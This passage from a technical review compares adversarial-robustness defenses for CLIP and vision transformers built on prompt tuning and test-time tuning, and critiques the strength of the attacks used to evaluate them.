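CLIP's main advantage over an ordinary classifier is that it can recognise a class from its name alone. To test whether robustness also carries over to unseen classes, researchers split each dataset's classes in half, train prompts on one half and test on both. For the unseen half, they keep the trained vectors and change only the class names that follow them.

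The table combines two studies that used this test on the same eleven datasets, with 16 training images per seen class and 100 steps of PGD at 1/255. The first row comes from Liu and colleagues and the others from Chen and colleagues, whose own method is disentangled prompt tuning.

| Image encoder | Prompts | Seen, clean | Seen, attacked | Unseen, clean | Unseen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
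| Standard | FAP | 70.5 | 38.1 | 49.6 | 21.9 |
| TeCoA | Hand-written | 54.4 | 40.1 | 55.6 | 41.6 |
| TeCoA | APT | 71.5 | 55.3 | 44.0 | 31.7 |
| TeCoA | Disentangled, text only | 72.8 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| TeCoA | FAP | 72.4 | 57.3 | 56.6 | 43.3 |
| TeCoA | Disentangled, both sides | 72.2 | 56.6 | 61.2 | 45.9 |

The first two rows compare FAP, which tunes prompts on a standard encoder, with TeCoA, which updates the encoder. TeCoA is slightly more robust even on the seen classes, although it had no training images from most of these datasets. On unseen classes, its robust accuracy is almost twice FAP's and its clean accuracy is 6 points higher. FAP is better only on clean images of seen classes, where its accuracy is 16 points higher.

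The TeCoA encoder trained on all of ImageNet, while FAP had only 16 images for each seen class. The "unseen" classes were also new only to the prompts, because the encoder had already trained on every ImageNet class, including many dog breeds that help with the pet dataset. This overlap can't explain the whole result, though, because TeCoA was more robust than FAP on the unseen classes of all eleven datasets, including satellite images (28.0% against 13.4%) and aircraft (9.5% against 4.2%).

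Adding learned prompts to the TeCoA encoder raised robust accuracy on the seen classes by 15 to 18 points. On the unseen classes, APT lowered it by 10 points. Disentangled text prompts were 6 points better than APT on the unseen classes but still worse than hand-written prompts. Only learned prompts for both the image and text encoders improved on the hand-written ones.

The results at 4/255 are similar. Robust accuracy on unseen classes was 16.1% with hand-written prompts, 11.0% with APT, 15.7% with disentangled text prompts, 16.2% with FAP and 17.8% with disentangled text and image prompts. Disentangled text prompts alone also scored lower than hand-written prompts on a FARE encoder and on a larger TeCoA encoder.

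These gains are smaller under a stronger attack. Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on the ten datasets other than ImageNet. Their published averages are too low because they divided the totals for ten datasets by eleven. The corrected accuracy on unseen classes was 14.5% with hand-written prompts, 13.4% with FAP and 15.2% with disentangled prompts on both sides. FAP was about a point below hand-written prompts, though it had been slightly ahead under PGD.

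Using a larger encoder helped more than any of the prompts. With hand-written prompts, a TeCoA version of ViT-L/14 scored 40.0% on unseen classes at 4/255, more than twice the smaller encoder's score. Adding APT lowered this to 32.5%, while disentangled prompts on both sides raised it only to 40.8%.

### Why text prompts overfit to the seen classes

Chen and colleagues tracked APT's loss during training on Caltech101. The loss on attacked images stayed stable for seen classes but rose steadily for unseen ones, where the gap between attacked and clean loss also widened. They call this robust generalisation overfitting. It appeared at several learning rates and at training lengths from 50 to 200 epochs.

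They blame features that identify the seen classes under attack but have no reliable link to the meaning of a class. Their example has two features and two classes. For the seen classes, the positive examples centre on (1.5, 3) and the negative ones on (−1.5, −3). A classifier that gives the second feature twice the weight of the first scores the positive centre at 1.5 + 6 = 7.5, which is above zero and therefore correct. For the unseen classes, the second feature switches sign, so the positive centre is at (1.5, −3). The same classifier scores it at 1.5 − 6 = −4.5 and misclassifies it. A classifier that ignored the second feature would classify both centres correctly.

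This shows how such a failure could happen, but most of the measured drop looks like ordinary overfitting. At 1/255, 75% of correct answers on unseen classes survived the attack with hand-written prompts, and 72% did with APT. If APT had kept the 75% rate, its robust accuracy would have been 32.9% rather than 31.7%. So about 9 of the 10 points it lost come from lower clean accuracy, and about 1 comes from the attack overturning a larger share of correct answers. The widening gap in loss doesn't contradict this, because loss also grows when a model becomes more confident in answers that were already wrong.

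Training length may explain some of the difference between APT and FAP. On most datasets, APT trained for 200 epochs with 16 images per class, while FAP trained for only ten epochs. Since the loss on unseen classes rises during training, APT might have done better if training had stopped earlier, as image classifiers do when training stops near their peak robustness.

Disentangled prompt tuning tries to keep the unreliable features out of the prompt. It trains a target prompt alongside several decoys, which the user discards after training. Let $t$, $d$ and $h$ be the text embeddings that come from the target, a decoy and the hand-written prompt. At each step, the program attacks the images using the target prompt, picks one decoy at random and trains both on the attacked images. The decoy's loss is

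$$L_{\text{CE}}(d) + \alpha\cos(d, h),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss. It rewards the decoy for classifying the attacked images without relying on the directions of the hand-written prompt. The target's loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(t) + \beta\|t - h\|_1 + \lambda\cos^2(\bar t, \bar d),$$

where the bars mark averages over the classes. The second term keeps the target close to the hand-written prompt, and the third pushes its average direction towards a right angle with the decoy's.

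At 4/255, removing the pull towards the hand-written prompt cut robust accuracy on unseen classes from 15.7% to 12.5%. Removing the right-angle term, which is the decoys' only influence on the target, cut it to 13.2%, so both parts help but the pull matters slightly more. A very strong pull would reproduce the hand-written prompt, which scored 16.1%. On unseen classes, the text-only method mostly recovers the robust accuracy that prompt tuning loses. It also keeps 27.5% robust accuracy on seen classes, compared with 14.6% for the hand-written prompt.

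The extra protection requires more memory and time in training. On ImageNet, disentangled text prompts used more than twice as much memory as APT and took 9.7 hours to train instead of 5.8. They are no slower at inference.

A theorem in the same paper says little about real error rates. It splits each image embedding into a semantic part and a shortcut part of length at most $B$, and assumes that the hand-written text embeddings contain no shortcut part. It also assumes that these embeddings classify the semantic part correctly, with a margin of at least $\gamma$, for all but a share $\zeta$ of images. The trained prompt's error is then at most $\zeta$ if

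$$\gamma > 2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}} + 2B\varepsilon_U,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ is the largest distance between a trained text embedding and the hand-written one, and $\varepsilon_U$ is the length of the largest shortcut part in the trained embeddings.

The hand-written prompt satisfies the condition because both quantities are zero for it, so its error rate can't exceed $\zeta$. At 4/255, it was wrong on about 84% of attacked images from unseen classes, so $\zeta$ must be at least about 84%. The theorem therefore allows error rates at least that high and gives no reason to expect the trained prompt to beat the hand-written one.

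Chen and colleagues also tried to separate the two parts in real embeddings from DTD, a dataset of textures. They trained a projection to pick out the part most useful for seen classes. With hand-written prompts, this part scored 15.7% under attack on seen classes and 10.7% on unseen ones. The remainder scored 9.8% and 15.0%, so it transferred better. However, in the main tests at 4/255, the unsplit embeddings scored 16.1% and 18.5%, higher than either part on both groups of classes.

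### Tying the prompts to the original CLIP

CAPT applies the idea behind PMG-AFT to prompts instead of encoder weights. Let $p$ and $\tilde p$ be the tuned model's predictions for a clean image and its attacked version, and $p_0$ the original CLIP's prediction for the clean image. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(p, y) + 100\left[(1-a)\,\text{KL}(\tilde p, p) + a\,\text{KL}(\tilde p, p_0)\right].$$

The share $a$ decides whether the prediction under attack should follow the tuned model or the original one. It is supposed to favour the more reliable of the two, but the published formula does the opposite. It can be rewritten as

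$$a = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + p_0(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ and $p_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the models give the correct class. If the tuned model gives it 80% and the original gives it 20%, then $a$ is 0.8, and most of the weight goes to the model that is probably wrong. The paper's pseudocode has the same formula, though the program behind the results may differ.

The next table gives averages over the six datasets listed earlier, for prompts trained on 16 images per class. All three methods use a TeCoA encoder, and the classes are the same in training and testing.

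| Prompts | 1/255, clean | 1/255, attacked | 4/255, clean | 4/255, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 49.5 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 12.0 |
| APT, shared vectors | 63.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 | 18.4 |
| CAPT | 71.6 | 50.3 | 68.4 | 33.9 |

CAPT needs enough training data to reach these scores. With one image per class, it averaged 33.4% accuracy under attack at 1/255, lower than the hand-written prompts. On ImageNet, also at 1/255, CAPT with 16 images per class was barely more robust than the hand-written prompts and about 2 points less robust than APT, but it was more accurate than either on clean images.

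CAPT's results at 4/255 are surprisingly good. On ImageNet, CAPT scored 61.0% on clean images and 21.7% under attack. Chen and colleagues trained FAP on the same kind of encoder with the same number of images per class and got 40.3% and 12.1%. The two methods are similar, since both put prompts in the first nine layers of each encoder and penalise differences between clean and attacked predictions. CAPT trained for 50 epochs rather than ten and used longer prompts, which may account for some of the gap, but an advantage this large needs independent replication.

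Guidance from the original CLIP seems to account for a small part of CAPT's success. Without it, CAPT's ImageNet accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 18.5%, well above APT's 12.3% in the same experiment. The guidance added 3.3 points on ImageNet's test images, 3.0 on a newly collected version of the test set, 0.4 on sketches and 1.0 on artistic renderings. The smaller gains on unfamiliar kinds of images suggest that preventing overfitting is not its main effect.

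The CAPT paper also trained prompts on ImageNet and tested them on ten other datasets, most of whose classes did not appear in training. CAPT was the most robust method on every dataset except EuroSAT, which consists of satellite images. The paper attributes this exception to how different these images are from ImageNet.

### LoRA as a middle case

Like prompt tuning, LoRA trains few weights, but it changes the image encoder, as TeCoA does. The tuned model therefore still works with hand-written prompts for any class. AdvLoRA and AdvCLIP-LoRA apply adversarial training to LoRA updates in vision-language models.

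The comparisons by Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues include neither TeCoA nor PMG-AFT, so they don't show how LoRA compares with either method on equal data. The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues' ImageNet experiments with ordinary image classifiers, where LoRA scored about 5 points lower than full fine-tuning under AutoAttack. A LoRA version of TeCoA might trail full fine-tuning by a similar amount on the training classes, although CLIP's text-based loss could change the result.

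Results on unseen classes are harder to predict. A low-rank update leaves less room to overfit, but even a rank-1 change can make a robust layer fragile. Prompts with only 8,192 trained weights also overfit badly in the tests above. A direct comparison would train LoRA and the full encoder with the same loss, images and number of attack steps, and tune the learning rate separately for each. It would then test both with the same hand-written prompts on datasets not used in training.

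## Does the robustness of tuned prompts survive an attacker who knows about them?

Most of the robustness does not survive in the clearest test. Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, combined prompt tuning with standard adversarial defences and measured up to 90% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 3% when the attack took the prompts into account. Prompts trained against this attack kept about 40% accuracy under PGD and 20% under AutoAttack, compared with 54% and 36% for full fine-tuning. For CLIP, the highest reported scores come from defences that adjust the prompts to each test image, but those scores were measured with weaker attacks than were possible.

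### How an attack can miss adversarial examples

PGD follows a model's gradients, so it fails when those gradients are misleading, even if adversarial examples are easy to find by other means. This is called gradient obfuscation. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so do 101 and 102. If the attack makes a change that small, the loss stays the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But if the attack raises the value to 105, it rounds to 112. The rounding has turned a change of 5 into a change of 16, which may even make the classifier easier to fool.

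Eskandar and colleagues list three causes, following earlier work by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Gradients can be wrong or missing, for example because of rounding. They can vary at random because the defence makes random choices. They can also shrink to nothing or grow out of control in a long computation.

Some results reveal obfuscation. Something is wrong if FGSM beats PGD, as it did in some of the tests by Ruan and colleagues. A black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, because extra information can't hurt the attacker. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the perturbation budget grows. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, so accuracy above chance means only that the attack failed.

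An attack that is badly configured or aimed at the wrong model produces the same signs. A defence that shows none of these signs may still fail against an untried attack.

### Attacks that leave out the prompts

Eskandar and colleagues tuned a ViT-Base in two ways, training a new output layer in both. The first method placed trained vectors in front of the image patches. The second used prefix tuning and also trained the network's first layer. They combined each method with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, then ran ten-step PGD with and without the prompts in place. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

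| Tuning and defence | Clean | FGSM, prompts left out | PGD, prompts left out | PGD, prompts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input prompts, adversarial training | 93.21 | 78.92 | 87.62 | 1.15 |
| Input prompts, TRADES | 89.79 | 79.65 | 84.87 | 1.01 |
| Prefix and first layer, adversarial training | 94.84 | 82.49 | 90.30 | 3.04 |
| Prefix and first layer, TRADES | 92.64 | 85.93 | 89.65 | 3.17 |

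When the attack leaves out the prompts, FGSM is stronger than PGD in every row. Transfer between models is a simpler and better explanation for this than gradient obfuscation, which Eskandar and colleagues infer from it. The attack computed its gradients on the frozen backbone without the prompts, so it was a transfer attack from a different model. PGD can lose to FGSM in transfer attacks because its many steps fit the details of the model that supplies the gradients. Once the attack included the prompts, the tuned model's gradients worked well enough to cut accuracy to almost zero.

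A black-box attack supports this reading. RayS, which only queries the tuned model for its answers, reduced the adversarially trained prefix model's accuracy to 5.06%, compared with 90.30% under the uninformed PGD attack and 3.04% under the informed one. White-box access therefore helps an attacker who uses the right model.

The failed defences also trained on attacks that left out the prompts. Their results show only that this shortcut doesn't work, not that adversarial training fails for prompts. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained prompts on a standard Swin-B kept 35% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

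### Training against attacks that include the prompts

ADAPT corrects the shortcut. If $\theta$ stands for the prompts, each training attack seeks

$$\delta_\theta = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} L_{\text{CE}}(f(\theta, x+\delta), y),$$

and training minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(\theta, x), y) + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The second term is either the classification loss on the attacked image (ADAPT-CE) or the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the attacked and clean images (ADAPT-KL). Apart from the clean-image term, ADAPT-CE is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues applied to the model the user will deploy.

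Every white-box attack in the next table includes the prompts. Prefix tuning trains about 820,000 weights, or 1% of the 86 million that full fine-tuning updates.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, adversarial training | 94.84 | 3.04 | 1.70 | 5.06 |
| Prefix, TRADES | 92.64 | 3.17 | 4.20 | 11.71 |
| Prefix, ADAPT-CE | 79.05 | 38.27 | 19.90 | 43.05 |
| Prefix, ADAPT-KL | 68.43 | 40.21 | 18.05 | 40.09 |
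| Full fine-tuning, adversarial training | 82.42 | 53.41 | 34.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, TRADES | 84.02 | 54.19 | 36.48 | 56.78 |

ADAPT's 40% is 14 points lower than full fine-tuning, although Eskandar and colleagues call it competitive, and ADAPT-KL is also 16 points less accurate on clean images. Under AutoAttack, ADAPT-CE is little more than half as accurate as full fine-tuning with TRADES. These AutoAttack scores may be too high, because a prefix trained with MART scored 12.10% under PGD and 15.25% under AutoAttack, which should be the harder test. The paper gives no attack budget, so its scores can't be compared directly with results at 8/255.

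Much of ADAPT's robustness comes from training the first layer of ViT-Base rather than from the prompts. That layer has 590,592 weights, about 72% of those that ADAPT trains. ADAPT-CE scored 38.27% under PGD with the first layer trained and 26.75% with it frozen. With the first layer frozen and prompts only at the input, it scored 15.24%.

Spreading the prompts over more layers also helped. With a fixed total of 96 vectors and a frozen first layer, accuracy under PGD rose from 18.34% when all the vectors were in one layer to 24.83% when they were split evenly across four, then stayed near 25% with up to twelve layers. Eskandar and colleagues suggest that input prompts only give the fragile backbone a different input, while vectors in later layers change how it processes the image.

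ADAPT saves storage but takes longer to train. It took 18 hours for 20 epochs, while full fine-tuning with TRADES took 13 hours for 40 epochs.

### When the attacker knows CLIP's text prompt

The tests of APT, AMPT and FAP attacked the trained prompts, but AdvPT's main test did not. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights of both CLIP encoders but doesn't know that the user has tuned the prompt.

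An attacker who knows the prompt can choose a better direction in which to move the image embedding. CLIP classifies that embedding linearly, so the most damaging move is directly against $w_y - w_j$, the difference between the text embeddings of the correct class and another class. In 512 dimensions, a move of the same length in an unrelated direction typically changes the gap between the two classes' scores by only about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or one twenty-third, as much. Real encoders don't let an attack move the embedding equally far in every direction, but the calculation shows why a prompt can appear to resist attacks that weren't aimed at its decision boundaries.

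Zhang and colleagues report no attack on the tuned prompt itself. Zhao and colleagues ran such an attack on an adversarially trained encoder and found that AdvPT, with 16 training images per class, was less than 3 points more robust than hand-written prompts. On a standard encoder, AdvPT's accuracy under such an attack would probably be close to zero.

The same caution applies to AdvPT's scores when it is combined with other defences. Zhang and colleagues randomly resized each image before classification. With ViT-B/16 and a perturbation budget of 16/255, average accuracy under PGD over eight datasets was 58.8% with resizing and hand-written prompts, and 74.5% with resizing and AdvPT. On the flower dataset, the combination scored 87.5% under attack, while AdvPT alone scored 87.6% on clean images. An attack that barely lowers accuracy at such a large budget was probably computed without the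 resizing step.

### Tuning a prompt for each test image

R-TPT needs no training data. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, start from the prompt "a photo of a" and adjust it separately for each test image. They make a batch of randomly altered views of the image, keep those that CLIP classifies most confidently, and take one training step on the prompt. An earlier method, TPT, lowers the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ over $B$ views, which splits into two parts:

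$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[H(p_b) + \text{KL}(p_b \,\|\, \bar p)\right].$$

The KL part pushes the views to agree, so if the attacked original is confidently wrong, it can pull the other views towards the wrong class. R-TPT therefore drops this part and lowers only the entropy of each view. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to views whose embeddings lie close to those of other views.

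Sheng and colleagues computed the adversarial examples on CLIP before any tuning. They argue that real attackers have the public model but don't know how the user has modified it. Their results therefore measure resistance to an uninformed attacker. With ViT-B/16 at 4/255, plain CLIP scored 0.0% on each of seven datasets, and R-TPT averaged 43.7%. (These averages leave out the aircraft dataset, where robust accuracy equals clean accuracy for every method, including undefended CLIP. The attack evidently failed to run there.)

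The tuned prompt contributes little to this defence. In a separate test with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP at a budget of 1/255, prompt tuning alone raised accuracy under attack from 2.4% to 3.6%. Averaging over views without tuning gave 41.3%, weighting the views raised that to 44.3%, and adding the tuned prompt raised it to 45.8%. Most of the defence comes from altering the image, which disrupts a perturbation the attacker fitted to the original pixels.

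R-TPT also makes a standard encoder look about as resistant as an adversarially trained one. On the same seven datasets at 4/255, about 66% of R-TPT's correct answers survived the attack with the standard ViT-B/16, and 69% did with a TeCoA version of ViT-B/32. Without R-TPT, almost none survived on the standard encoder. An attack designed with knowledge of R-TPT would probably show a larger gap between the two encoders.

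*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes prompts in both of CLIP's encoders. It starts with prompts adversarially trained on ImageNet and updates them in one step for each test image, using the most confident 10% of 64 views of the image. The step lowers the entropy of the average prediction across these views and moves the mean and variance of each layer's features towards values recorded on ImageNet with clean-trained and adversarially trained prompts. With ViT-B/16 and separate prompts for the two encoders, TAPT raised average accuracy over eleven datasets from 17.2% to 53.8% under AutoAttack at 1/255.

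Wang and colleagues describe a white-box attacker, but this attacker alters the image before inference. Their attack formula includes CLIP's encoders but not the tuning step. The Caltech101 scores for a version that links the two sets of prompts also suggest that the attack leaves out tuning.

| Prompts | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after training on ImageNet | 61.7 | 53.2 |
| Tuned for each image by TAPT | 81.0 | 81.5 |

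AutoAttack is 8.5 points more effective than PGD against the fixed prompts, but this advantage disappears when TAPT changes them.

Wang and colleagues also tested letting the prompt carry over from one image to the next. Resetting it only after every 32 images raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 49.9% to 51.6%, but never resetting it cut accuracy to 0.5%. They recommend resetting it after every image, partly because an attacker could otherwise submit images that spoil the prompt for later users.

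A full attack on either method would have to account for the random views and the tuning step. Tuning is awkward for PGD because both methods use Adam or a close variant, whose first step is approximately

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_\theta H(x, \theta)),$$

where $H$ stands for the loss that the method lowers. Each number in the prompt moves up or down by about the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. A small change to the image usually leaves these signs alone, so the gradient through the tuning step is close to zero, just as with rounding. An attacker can get around this by rerunning the tuning at every PGD step, treating the new prompt as fixed while computing the gradient, and averaging over several sets of views. At 0.58 seconds per image for R-TPT with 64 views, 100 such steps would take at least a minute for each set. That is slow but feasible.

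Newer methods refine the same approach. *SS-TPT* (2026) uses a measure of each view's quality to guide both tuning and prediction. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) reports that its method, A-TPT, averages 45.7% accuracy under attack with ViT-B/16. The paper's scores for undefended CLIP on ImageNet and four variants exactly match those of Sheng and colleagues, so it probably used the same attack on the untuned model. A-TPT averaged 35.8% on those five datasets, barely above R-TPT's 35.4%.

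### The bidirectional method

Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting (CLBP) has the most impressive scores. Liu and colleagues introduced it in May 2026, in the study that compared TeCoA, FAP and other CLIP defences trained on ImageNet. CLBP scored 58.42% on ImageNet under ten-step PGD at 1/255, while the adversarially trained prompts on both sides scored about 22%. Its clean accuracy was 65.96%, higher than the original CLIP's.

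CLBP trains two small networks and leaves CLIP's encoders frozen. One network turns the text embeddings of a hand-written prompt into prompts for the image encoder. The other uses the resulting image embedding to adjust the text prompt, and the new text embeddings produce new image prompts. CLBP does this for 32 random views of each image and averages the predictions, again favouring views that resemble the others.

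The loop itself seems to matter little. Liu and colleagues prove that it settles at a fixed point, and they measured how far the image embedding starts from that point. The distance was about two millionths before the first update, for embeddings of length 1. Adjusting the text raised accuracy under attack on DTD, the texture dataset, from 38.5% to 54.5%, but feeding the new text back into the image encoder hardly moved the image embedding. A second theorem bounds how far an attack can move the fixed point by

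$$\frac{L_x}{1-q}\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $q$ measures the strength of the feedback. $L_x$ is the sensitivity of the prompted image encoder to its input, which is exactly what makes a standard encoder fragile, and the theorem assumes that some bound on it exists without showing that it is small.

The random views matter far more. On DTD at 4/255, CLBP's accuracy under attack was 10.3% with one view, 47.2% with four and 47.3% with 32. Random views can also mislead an attacker, because an attack computed from the gradient for one set may not work on the next.

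Liu and colleagues say they attacked the complete procedure with full knowledge of every component, but several results suggest that the main attack was weak. On pets, the procedure's accuracy under two of AutoAttack's attacks fell only from 78.6% to 68.9% when the perturbation budget rose from 1/255 to 4/255, while FAP's fell from 30.2% to 12.3%. Also on pets, running PGD from eight random starting points instead of one cut the accuracy of a CLBP model trained on 16 images per class from 85.2% to 54.9%.

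They also ran a more suitable attack, which averages the gradient over several random draws of the views at each of 100 PGD steps. The next table compares it with the main attack at 1/255. FAP uses fixed prompts and no random views, so its scores are for ordinary PGD.

| Training data | Test set | CLBP, main attack | CLBP, one draw | CLBP, four draws | FAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Caltech101 | 86.94 | 79.55 | 73.14 | 66.13 |
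| ImageNet | DTD | 38.95 | 34.28 | 28.72 | 16.49 |
| 16 images per class | Caltech101 | 92.01 | 68.64 | 60.37 | 67.33 |
| 16 images per class | DTD | 57.57 | 22.93 | 19.28 | 31.33 |

When trained on ImageNet, CLBP stays ahead of FAP, but its lead shrinks from 21 to 7 points on Caltech101 and from 22 to 12 on DTD. When trained on 16 images per class from the test dataset, CLBP falls below FAP on both. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain is not an artefact of gradient obfuscation, but their results support this only in part, and only for the model trained on ImageNet.

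The one-draw column is hard to reconcile with the main results. Attacking the complete random procedure with one draw per step should be almost the same as running ordinary PGD through it. Yet on DTD the one-draw attack cut the 16-image model's accuracy from 57.57% to 22.93%, so the main attack may have left out the random views or handled them differently.

R-TPT also did worse under the averaged attack. With four draws, it scored 45.8% on Caltech101 and 12.8% on DTD. Sheng and colleagues measured 82.0% and 32.8% at four times the budget, though possibly with a different version of CLIP. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the averaged attack included R-TPT's tuning step, so even the lower scores may be too high.

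Increasing the number of draws from one to four lowered CLBP's accuracy by about 4 to 8 points in every row. More than four were not tested and might lower it further. The averaged attack was run only on Caltech101 and DTD. The 58.42% accuracy on ImageNet comes from the main attack alone, and it is an upper bound that a better attack could lower considerably.
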